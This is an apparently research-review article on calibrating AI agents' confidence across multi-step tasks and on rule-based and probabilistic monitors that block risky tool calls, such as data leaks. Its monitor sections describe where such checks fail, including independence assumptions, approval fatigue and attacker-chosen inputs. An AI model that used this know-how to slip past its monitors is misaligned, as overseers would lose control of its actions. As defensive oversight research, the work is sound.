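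Even perfectly calibrated confidence at every step doesn't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed, as Lin and colleagues prove with a coin flip. Suppose an agent performs two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the task succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated for each step, but the task never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidence values gives 0.25 in both cases.

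For two steps, the correlation ρ between their outcomes supplies the missing information:

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both steps have an accuracy of 0.9 and the correlation between their successes is 0.5, the task succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps were independent.

With three or more steps, knowing each step's success rate and the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose two steps each succeed when their own fair coin lands heads, and a third succeeds when the two coins match. Any two of these steps are independent, and all three succeed a quarter of the time. If the third step instead succeeds when the coins differ, any two steps are still independent, but the three steps never all succeed.

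### The exact product

There is a product that is always right, whatever the dependence:

$$P(\text{all steps succeed})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the example with correlation 0.5, the second step succeeds 90% of the time overall, but 95% after a success and 45% after a failure. The exact probability that both steps succeed is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

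A step's average accuracy $p_t$ includes runs that had already gone wrong. To estimate $q_t$, engineers have to count only the runs without an earlier error. They can also test the step separately, but its inputs have to resemble those it would receive if all the earlier steps had succeeded.

If early errors cause later ones, $q_t$ is higher than $p_t$, and multiplying the average accuracies underestimates how often the task succeeds. Lin and colleagues derive the size of the difference:

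$$q_t-p_t=\rho_t\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

$R_{t-1}$ is the probability that all steps before t succeeded, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between that event and success at step t. The last factor is 0.33 when 90% of runs are still free of errors and 3 when only 10% are, so even a weak correlation can matter late in a long task.

Multiplying an agent's stated confidence values often gives a result that is far too high, because the values are too high. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answer chains of four school mathematics questions, each chain in one conversation. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. Multiplying the stated confidence values gave a predicted success rate of 84%, while multiplying the actual accuracies gave 37%. The actual success rate was 42%. Overconfidence had raised the estimate by 47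 percentage points, and treating the answers as independent had lowered it by 5.

The exact product is also hard to estimate because few runs reach the later steps. If 5% of the remaining runs go wrong at each step, only about 40 of 500 test runs reach the 50th step without an error. A company that has complete runs can count how many succeeded. If the agent settles 59 disputes without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson calculation gives 95% confidence that it settles at least 95% of such disputes. Those 59 runs contain 2,950 steps. Reaching the same conclusion from step accuracy and the additive rule would take about 3,000 independent steps without an error, so testing steps separately requires about as much data.

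### Errors that an agent can repair

These formulas assume that one failed step ruins the task. But agents often recover from a failed step by repeating a query or changing their plan. An agent that opens the wrong file may notice and open the right one, and multiplying step accuracies would count that successful task as a failure.

Lin and colleagues discuss another definition, in which a step succeeds if the task can still succeed afterwards. Opening the wrong file then counts as a success, while sending confidential prices to the wrong supplier may count as a failure. Under this definition, a task succeeds exactly when all its steps do, even if the agent repairs some mistakes. The definition also removes the paradox of the task that never succeeds. The first step of that task always counts as a failure, because nothing the agent does next can make the task succeed, so a confidence of 0.5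 is no longer calibrated.

If a step counts as successful only when the task can still succeed after it, nobody can tell whether the step succeeded by looking at it alone. The answer depends on what comes later, so estimating it means estimating whether the whole task will succeed, which is the original problem.

A Markov chain can represent repairs directly. It describes an agent as moving between situations, with fixed probabilities for each move. Suppose an agent that is on track finishes its task with probability 0.90, makes a repairable error with probability 0.08 and makes a fatal one with probability 0.02. After a repairable error, it gets back on track half the time and otherwise fails. If r is its probability of success while on track, then

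$$r = 0.90 + 0.08\times 0.5\times r,$$

which gives r = 0.9375. The answer depends on how engineers define the situations. For example, this chain gives an agent the same chance of recovery after its tenth error as after its first, which is wrong if the agent has a limited number of steps.

### Confidence while a task is under way

To decide which run to stop, the company needs a confidence value for each run while the agent is still working, not just a success rate for disputes in general. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can provide such a value. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, in at most six steps each. Qwen3.5-9B (512 runs) and Llama-3.1-8B (416 runs) carried out simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark in at most 50 steps each.

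At every step, the agent stated how likely it was to complete the whole task. The researchers compared each stated probability with the final outcome. As a baseline, they fitted a formula that used only the step number and no information about what the agent had done. The table gives the calibration error, where lower is better, and AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and benchmark | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
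|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures. Successful runs end early there, while failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, so an agent still working at step 45 is probably stuck. With Qwen3.5-9B, runs of the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and 97% succeeded, while runs of the hardest type took 46 steps and 13.5% succeeded.

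Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. This is probably because its confidence rose as runs got longer, and long runs usually failed.

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence separated successes from failures slightly better than the step number did, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number was uninformative (AUROC 0.495). Gemini's stated confidence discriminated better, but its calibration error was 0.248, more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's.

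The comparison favours the baseline in one respect, because the researchers had fitted it to outcomes but had not corrected the stated confidence values. When they applied isotonic regression to Llama's stated confidence, its calibration error fell below 0.001. But the corrected confidence was practically constant at 11%, the share of checkpoints that belonged to successful runs, so it was useless for choosing which run to stop.

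A baseline also must not use the total length of a run, which isn't available to a monitor until the run ends. In the HotpotQA test, 77% of Qwen's three-step runs succeeded, but only 13% of its six-step runs did. Adding the total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

### Late overconfidence

A single calibration error computed over all checkpoints can hide errors that change during a run. The next table shows Qwen2.5-32B's results on HotpotQA at each step. The gap is stated confidence minus actual success, in percentage points, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The last column gives the gap after applying one isotonic correction to all checkpoints together.

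| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated confidence | Actual success | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

The agent was too cautious at the start and too confident at the end. The correction cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028, but it hardly changed the calibration gap at step 4 and widened it at steps 5 and 6. The runs that got that far are the ones an operator would most want to stop, but there were too few of them to have much influence on the correction.

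All four models were overconfident late in their runs. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Over the same steps, Llama's was 30 and then 83 points too high. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error in confidence separately for each part of a run, along with its sign and the number of runs used to calculate it.

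ALFWorld comes with a program that can plan the rest of a task from any point, so the researchers could also check individual steps. They counted a step as wrong if it lengthened the remaining plan. By this measure, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in individual steps was too low throughout the run, even when its confidence in the whole task was far too high, so correcting one would not correct the other.

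The same data show that the steps are not independent. Multiplying the step accuracies gave a prediction that 49% of runs would complete 20 steps without a wrong step, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

In runs where Qwen3.5-9B took a wrong step, the first came about a third of the way through, and the model's stated confidence in that step averaged 86%. The agent later got back to where it had been before the error in 60% of these runs, but only 10% of the runs succeeded, because undoing the error had used up too many of the 50 steps. Roughly a fifth of the runs without a wrong step also failed, since a step that makes no progress doesn't count as wrong.

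The 50-step results come from two small open models in one simulated environment, so stronger agents may behave differently. The HotpotQA runs include a stronger model but are very short.

### Estimating success from the whole run

Several methods combine information from all steps into one estimate. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method of Zhang and colleagues that computes 48 features of an agent's run, uses four kinds of information:

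- how the token probabilities change from step to step;
- how much they vary within a step;
- their values in the first and last steps;
- the number and length of the steps.

Like a probe, the method turns these features into a probability with a simple weighted formula. Because the formula has so few weights, a few hundred runs are enough to fit it. Zhang and colleagues found that it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks when trained on 100 to 400 runs. The most important single feature usually described the first or last step.

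The formula can transfer between similar tasks. After training on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it did about as well on HotpotQA as a formula trained on HotpotQA itself. But when it was trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied to the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, its probabilities were far off, presumably because the agent succeeds much more often on MMLU-Pro. The calibration error was 0.504, compared with 0.031 after training on the exam itself. The formula still ranked runs equally well, with AUROC unchanged at about 0.64.

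A formula trained on seven benchmarks that did not include GAIA had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 against 0.686. Both calibration errors depend on labels from a language model that agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of cases, so small differences between methods mean little. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

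A different approach is to measure the uncertainty of each step and give more weight to steps where the agent seems to be losing its way. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the values with this formula:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

$U_i$ is the uncertainty of step i, computed from token probabilities, and $W_i$ is that step's weight. Squaring makes a single very uncertain step count for more. If four equally weighted steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their average is 0.3, but the formula gives 0.46.

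To choose the weights, a small language model measures how far the agent's work has moved from the question and how well each action fits the information it returned. A statistical model then estimates whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. The table compares the AUROC of SAUP with the AUROC of the best method that uses only the last step and that of the same formula with equal weights.

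| Model and benchmark | Last step only | Equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.787 |
| Llama 3 70B, StrategyQA | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4o, StrategyQA | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.755 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.778 |

The weights helped a lot on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning, but they did not help for GPT-4o on HotpotQA. They also require people to label example runs by hand, which Zhao and colleagues call costly and prone to error. The method produces a score rather than a probability, and the researchers measured only how well the score separates correct runs from incorrect ones. A company would have to calibrate the score on complete runs before comparing it with a threshold based on costs.

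UProp, another method that Lin and colleagues describe, measures the epistemic uncertainty in a sequence of decisions. It splits the total into one contribution per step:

$$I(\theta;a_{1:T}\mid s_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\theta;a_t\mid h_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for what the model is unsure about, $a_t$ is the action at step t, $s_0$ is the starting situation and $h_{t-1}$ is everything that happened before step t. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. UProp estimates each term by sampling alternative decisions and comparing the actions they lead to. Engineers can use the terms to find which decisions contribute most to the uncertainty.

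Sampling ten alternatives at each of 50 steps takes 500 extra outputs. If the agent sends emails or deletes files, each run also changes the environment, so a second run doesn't measure the same thing.

Run length may explain part of the success of such methods. Zhang and colleagues pooled 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks and found that the five features for the number and length of steps had an AUROC of 0.783 on their own, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. Pooling probably raises both figures, because a formula can score well partly by recognising runs from the easier benchmarks. Lin and colleagues did not test Holistic Trajectory Calibration, SAUP or UProp, and they found no shared collection of agent runs from different fields on which to compare such methods. It is therefore unknown whether any of the three would have beaten the step number on ALFWorld.

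## Rule-based monitors that compute with uncertain facts

Estimating whether a run will succeed doesn't stop the agent from doing something harmful halfway through. If the invoice company's agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, settling the dispute afterwards doesn't undo the damage. The company can reduce this risk with a monitor that checks each tool call against explicit rules before it runs.

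### Checking a tool call against rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor of this kind called FORGE. When an agent tries to call a tool, FORGE holds the call and gathers facts about it, such as its arguments, the user the agent is acting for, and the earlier messages and files that may have influenced it. A rule engine then decides whether to allow the call. Users write the rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The invoice company could use this rule:

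```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks any action that sends something outside the company and carries secret data. Under two further rules, an event carries secret data if it reads a sensitive file or if it depends on an earlier event that carries secret data. The engine applies the second of these repeatedly, so it can follow a secret through any number of copies and summaries.

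FORGE guarantees that calls forbidden by its rules will not run, provided it intercepts every relevant call and receives true facts. The check typically takes less than a millisecond. In one test, agents needed a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. They made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. They reached the right answer in all 30 runs.

The facts are harder to guarantee when they come from a learned component. A database can show whether a recipient works for the company, but a classifier gives only a probability that a free-text message is sensitive. FORGE's rules need a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off probability. Palumbo and colleagues suggest extending the rules to propagate the probability to the decision.

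Few monitors for agents do this yet. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study in its collection that treats safety probabilistically. That study, *ProbGuard* (2025), fits a Markov chain to an agent's past behaviour and uses it to predict violations.

### Separate cut-offs and a joint limit

Suppose the agent is about to forward two messages in one email. The classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the rule engine treats both as certainly harmless. But the email leaks data if either message is sensitive. If the two are never sensitive together, the probability of a leak is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the second is sensitive only when the first is, the probability is 0.45. If they are independent, it is about 0.59. A company that accepts a risk of at most 0.5 per email should block this one unless it knows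 more about how the messages are related.

The company could instead divide its limit equally and use a cut-off of 0.25 for each message. Like any division of a failure budget, this is safe, but it would also block an email with risks of 0.45 and 0.02, whose combined risk is at most 0.47. Applying one limit to the combined risk allows that email and still blocks the first one.

Dividing the error limit across the steps of a long run requires a lot of calibration data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses monitors that rely on a fallible judge, a model that scores whether an action breaks a rule. If a run has H steps, engineers can use conformal risk control to set the judge's threshold so that it misses at most a share δ/H of violations at each step. The monitor then has at most a probability δ of letting a violation through during the run. For 50 steps and a δ of 5%, each check may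 miss only 0.1% of violations, and calibrating the threshold to that limit takes at least 999 known violations. Engineers can avoid dividing by H if they calibrate on complete runs.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 legitimate and 35 forbidden requests, using half of the requests for calibration and the rest for testing. With a target of missing at most 5% of forbidden requests, every judge had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, since a 5% guarantee requires at least 19 forbidden requests for calibration and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. With a 10% target, calibration was possible, but the small open model Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

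### Probabilistic logic that assumes independence

ProbLog is one of the programming languages that combine rules with probabilities. A programmer attaches a probability to each fact, and the software computes the probability of a conclusion. ProbLog treats these facts as mutually independent (*On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, 2010).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses ProbLog to check actions. In its example, an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8 and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating has a crash probability of 0.72. The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a controller was equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking is safe, the shield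 lowers the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22%.

Assuming independence can overstate the benefit of repeating a safeguard, as with the company's second invoice reader. If a redaction tool, which removes sensitive data from files, doesn't recognise a certain kind of account number, running it again won't remove those numbers. A ProbLog programmer can represent this by adding a fact for the shared cause, "the tool doesn't recognise this kind of number", but has to know about the cause and supply its probability.

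*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) uses made-up medical probabilities to show how large the error from assuming independence can be. A patient with chest pain has a 3% chance of an abnormal heart trace and a 2% chance of a high level of troponin, a blood marker. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.06%. But if 90% of patients with chest pain and high troponin also have an abnormal trace, the chance of both is 1.8%. In the full example, the program estimates the risk of heart disease at 0.07% when it assumes independence, and at between 1.5% and 2.1% when it uses the known correlation.

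The second result is a range because the known correlation doesn't determine the whole joint distribution. Wang and colleagues' system, Praline, accepts whatever correlations the user knows and computes the lowest and highest probabilities consistent with them. *ShieldAgent* (2025) instead learns weights for its safety rules, and these weights determine a joint distribution over the facts. This gives a single estimate, but its accuracy depends on the learned weights.

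Researchers also disagree about how assuming independence affects networks that learn through logical rules. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that the assumption biases such networks towards overconfidence. Suppose the available information shows that exactly one of two messages contains a bank account number, but not which. If a network gives each message a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it assigns a 25% probability to both containing the number and 25% to neither, although neither case is possible. It can avoid this only by becoming certain that one particular message contains the number. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) disputes this criticism. Later that year, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues,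 2025) proved that a network that assumes independence can never represent uncertainty over some combinations of concepts. A monitor that receives its probabilities from elsewhere doesn't have this training problem, but its designers still have to choose how to combine them.

### The worst case for a shared file

A method published in June 2026 computes the highest risk that any dependence between the facts could produce. The monitor needs a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each uncertain fact. For a redaction tool, the upper bound could be a Clopper-Pearson bound on its failure rate. The monitor also needs a rule for how each tool passes on sensitivity:

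| Type of operation | When the output is sensitive |
|---|---|
| Copy | When the input is sensitive |
| Merge | When at least one input is sensitive |
| Redact | When the input is sensitive and redaction fails |
| Create a clean file | Never |
| Create a sensitive file | Always |

Suppose an employee asks an agent to share two files with an outside vendor. The agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and tries to send the copy. The classifier gives A a 0.9 probability of being sensitive and B a 0.2 probability. Redaction fails with probability 0.1.

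The monitor turns these operations into a derivation graph, which links each fact to the facts it follows from. The redacted version of A is sensitive if A is sensitive and redaction fails. The merged file is sensitive if B or the redacted version of A is sensitive. The copy is sensitive if the merged file is.

If the three starting facts are independent, the redacted version of A is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability of a leak is then

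$$0.09+0.2-0.09\times 0.2=0.272$$

To find the worst case, the monitor considers every possible joint distribution of the three facts. This one produces the most leaks:

| A sensitive | Redaction fails | B sensitive | Probability | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 | No |
| No | No | No | 0.1 | No |

In this distribution, A is sensitive with probability 0.9, redaction fails with probability 0.1 and B is sensitive with probability 0.2, which matches what the monitor knows. The leak probability is 0.3, and no distribution that matches can give more, because a leak requires that redaction fails or B is sensitive, and those probabilities add up to 0.3. Calculated step by step, the Fréchet bounds limit the redacted file's risk to 0.1 and the merged file's risk to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks any action with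 a leak risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor blocks this one, while a monitor that assumes independence allows it.

The result depends on what the 10% failure rate measures. If redaction fails on 10% of sensitive files like A, the redacted version is sensitive with probability exactly 0.09, without assuming independence. The worst case is then 0.29, and the company can send the file. Engineers who record only the tool's overall failure rate lose this information.

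In this kind of problem, only the upper bounds affect the worst case, because a more sensitive input never makes the output less sensitive. If each of the three upper bounds holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence, so the company can claim only 85% confidence in the bound on leaks.

### The exact calculation and a faster one

A complete assignment of true or false to the starting facts is called a world. Write μ(w) for the probability of world w. If $\ell_f$ and $u_f$ are the bounds for fact f, the exact worst case is

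$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{w:\ \text{leak}}\mu(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_f\le\sum_{w:\ f\ \text{true}}\mu(w)\le u_f,\quad \sum_w\mu(w)=1,\quad \mu(w)\ge 0$$

This is a linear program, because every sum is linear in the unknown probabilities. The idea goes back to Nils Nilsson's 1986 probabilistic logic, which *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes. The difficulty is that the number of worlds doubles with each added fact. Three facts give 8 worlds, and thirty give about a billion. *Compressed Constraints in Probabilistic Logic and Their Revision* (2013) notes that even ten sentences can produce a thousand worlds.

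The June 2026 method keeps track only of the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together. It stores them in a matrix M. For 60 facts, including those that the rules derive, the matrix has 1,891 different entries. Pairs are enough to express the rules because the method splits larger operations into smaller ones. A merge of three files, for instance, becomes two merges of two. If fact v requires both u and w, its probability is the pair entry $M_{u,w}$. If it requires at least one of them, then

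$$P(v)=P(u)+P(w)-M_{u,w}$$

The computer searches for the matrix M with the highest leak probability. Without another condition, it could choose pair probabilities that can't all hold together. Suppose three facts are each true half the time and no two are ever true together. This is possible for any one pair, but not for all three pairs at once. The average number of true facts would be 1.5. Since the number could only be 0 or 1, it would equal its own square, so the average of its square would also be 1.5. But the average of a square can't be lower than the square of the average, which here is 2.25. Requiring M to be positive semidefinite rules out this contradiction for every weighted sum of facts. The problem then becomes a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve in polynomial time.

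The result is still a valid upper bound. Every real joint distribution produces a matrix that meets all the conditions, so the search includes the true worst case. The search may also include matrices that no distribution could produce, but these can only raise the maximum. The monitor may therefore block an acceptable action, but it won't underestimate the risk.

The tightness of the bound depends on the conditions. In the file example, the published conditions allow a leak probability of about 0.50, partly because they permit a pair of facts to have a negative probability. Adding the limits that a pair's probability can't be negative or exceed the probability of either fact lowers the result to exactly 0.300. The researchers' software presumably enforces these limits or something equivalent, because the test results are so accurate.

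Users can add what they know about correlations. If two facts are positively correlated, the probability that both are true is at least the product of their probabilities. The product makes the problem harder to solve when the probabilities are unknown, so the method replaces it with linear limits. For the two messages with risks of 0.45 and 0.25, knowing that they are positively correlated lowers the worst case from 0.70 to about 0.59.

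### Accuracy and speed

The researchers tested the method on 197 agent trajectories from Intercode, a set of command-line tasks, and 377 from ATBench, which covers a wider range of tools. They ended each Intercode trajectory with an added step in which the agent shared its output. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk exceeded a limit of 20%, 50% or 80%. The table shows the percentage of unsafe actions each monitor blocked.

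| Monitor | Intercode, 20% | Intercode, 50% | Intercode, 80% | ATBench, 20% | ATBench, 50% | ATBench, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Praline | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Independence, by random sampling | 60.0 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| Separate cut-off for each fact | 71.6 | 70.2 | 93.9 | 83.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |

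The first two rows have perfect scores because an upper bound on the worst case can't miss an action whose worst case is over the limit. The real test is therefore how often the methods block actions unnecessarily. All of the semidefinite program's blocks were justified, except on ATBench at the 80% limit, where 98.3% were. On Intercode, 97% to 98% of Praline's blocks were justified. Praline sometimes reached its 15-second limit and had to use a looser bound.

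The comparison with the monitor that assumes independence is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers defined an unsafe action by its worst case, which that monitor doesn't try to compute. The monitor also drew each probability at random from between its bounds. When the researchers repeated the Intercode test using the upper bounds, still assuming independence, the share of unsafe actions blocked rose from 60% to 96% at the 20% limit. At the other limits, it rose from 70% to 83% and from 64% to 94%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from drawing probabilities at random instead of using the upper bounds.

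Assuming independence can also cause unnecessary blocking. When the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated, only 61% of blocks by the monitor that assumed independence were justified at the 20% limit, compared with 98% for the semidefinite program. If two files contain the same data and each has a risk of 0.45, merging them leaves the risk at 0.45, but assuming independence gives about 0.70. The test must have required some minimum strength of correlation, because otherwise independence would have been a permitted case, and the risk computed under it couldn't have exceeded the worst case.

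The semidefinite program took an average of 0.22 seconds on Intercode and 0.30 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline. It was slower than Praline on six larger analyses of whether cryptographic software leaks information, taking 1.9 seconds compared with 0.33. Even its shortest average time is hundreds of times longer than FORGE's yes-or-no check.

### Realistic probabilities and long runs

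The tests show that the semidefinite program closely matches the exact calculation on small cases, but not how often either would prevent a real leak in a company. The researchers generated the classifier bounds and redaction failure rates at random. They also excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because they couldn't compute the exact worst case for larger ones.

Real detectors can miss a lot of sensitive data. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for personal-data detection, the open-source tool Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Suppose 20% of a company's files are sensitive, and a detector finds 77% of them without false alarms. A file that it passes still has a 5.4% chance of being sensitive. With a detector that finds only 7%, the chance is 18.9%, barely below the original 20%. To limit the leak risk to 1%,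 the company would have to block even the files that either detector passes. The tests didn't include limits anywhere near that low.

A detector's raw score can't serve as the upper bound either, so engineers have to calibrate it first. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) tried to set thresholds so that each detector flagged only 0.1% of conversations. No threshold worked for several detectors because they gave the maximum score of 1.0 to more than 0.1% of conversations.

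The worst-case risk approaches 100% on long runs. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a risk of at most 2%, the upper bound on the combined risk is 100%. The combined risk would be at most 64% if the files' risks were independent, and at most 2% if all the files contained the same data. Tighter probability bounds and known correlations slow the increase, but without them no valid method can give a smaller upper bound.

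Monitors with yes-or-no labels have a similar problem. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels the model's output conservatively. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that an agent's label can therefore soon become too restrictive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source, which could distinguish a one-word summary from a full copy.

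Someone also has to write a rule for every tool. This is easy for a command that copies a file. It is harder for commands that run other commands, which the researchers had to model by hand even in the simple Intercode tasks. Agents also often write and run new scripts, whose behaviour nobody can describe in advance. If a rule treats an operation as harmless when it copies sensitive data, the calculated bound can be too low.

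When the graph is too large or a tool has no rule, the monitor can ask the user. But frequent requests lead to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users may therefore not catch every case the monitor passes on.

Finally, the calculation takes each tool's failure rate as given. If an attacker can choose files on which the tool is more likely to fail, a rate measured on ordinary files is too low and the bound on leaks no longer holds.

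## Repeating, voting and checking to reduce errors

The leak calculation in the previous section takes the redaction tool's 10% failure rate as given. Engineers can try to lower such a rate without building a better tool, either by running several components on the same task and taking a vote, or by checking each output and trying again when the check fails.

### Reliable results from unreliable parts

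Early electronic computers relied on vacuum tubes, which failed often. John von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) showed how to build a dependable machine from such parts. His design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and each logic element with many copies. Further elements restore the majority's signal on wires that have gone wrong, so errors don't build up from one stage to the next. If each part is reliable enough and fails independently of the others, adding copies can make a wrong result as unlikely as the designer wants.

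The simplest version is a vote among three. Suppose three components answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\times 0.1^2\times 0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

The first term covers the cases in which exactly two are wrong, and the second those in which all three are.

Now suppose that all the voters fail together on 1% of cases, perhaps because the scan is unreadable. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so it makes independent errors on about 9.1% of the remaining cases.

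| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 1% shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| 101 | Practically 0 | 1.00% |

Because of the shared failures, no number of voters can bring the error below 1%. These failures cause almost all the remaining errors with nine voters but make little difference with three, so a test with three would barely reveal them.

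Voting increases errors on cases that most voters get wrong. If each of three voters has a 60% chance of error on a difficult case, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, and adding voters pushes that figure towards 100%. This limits what a company can gain by sampling one model repeatedly, because the vote selects the model's most common answer, right or wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Among thousands of samples from Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, at least one was right on 98% of the problems, but the majority answer was right on only about 43%.

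### Programs by different authors

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write versions of the same program. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two such versions and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The method works as well as the independence formula predicts only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

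Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Working separately, they all followed the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

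About half of the faults appeared in more than one version, often at both universities. Some programmers, checking whether three points lie on a line, handled an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different result when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

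Knight and Leveson's result comes from one small application. They concluded only that the independence formula can overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and they replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through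 all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this error.

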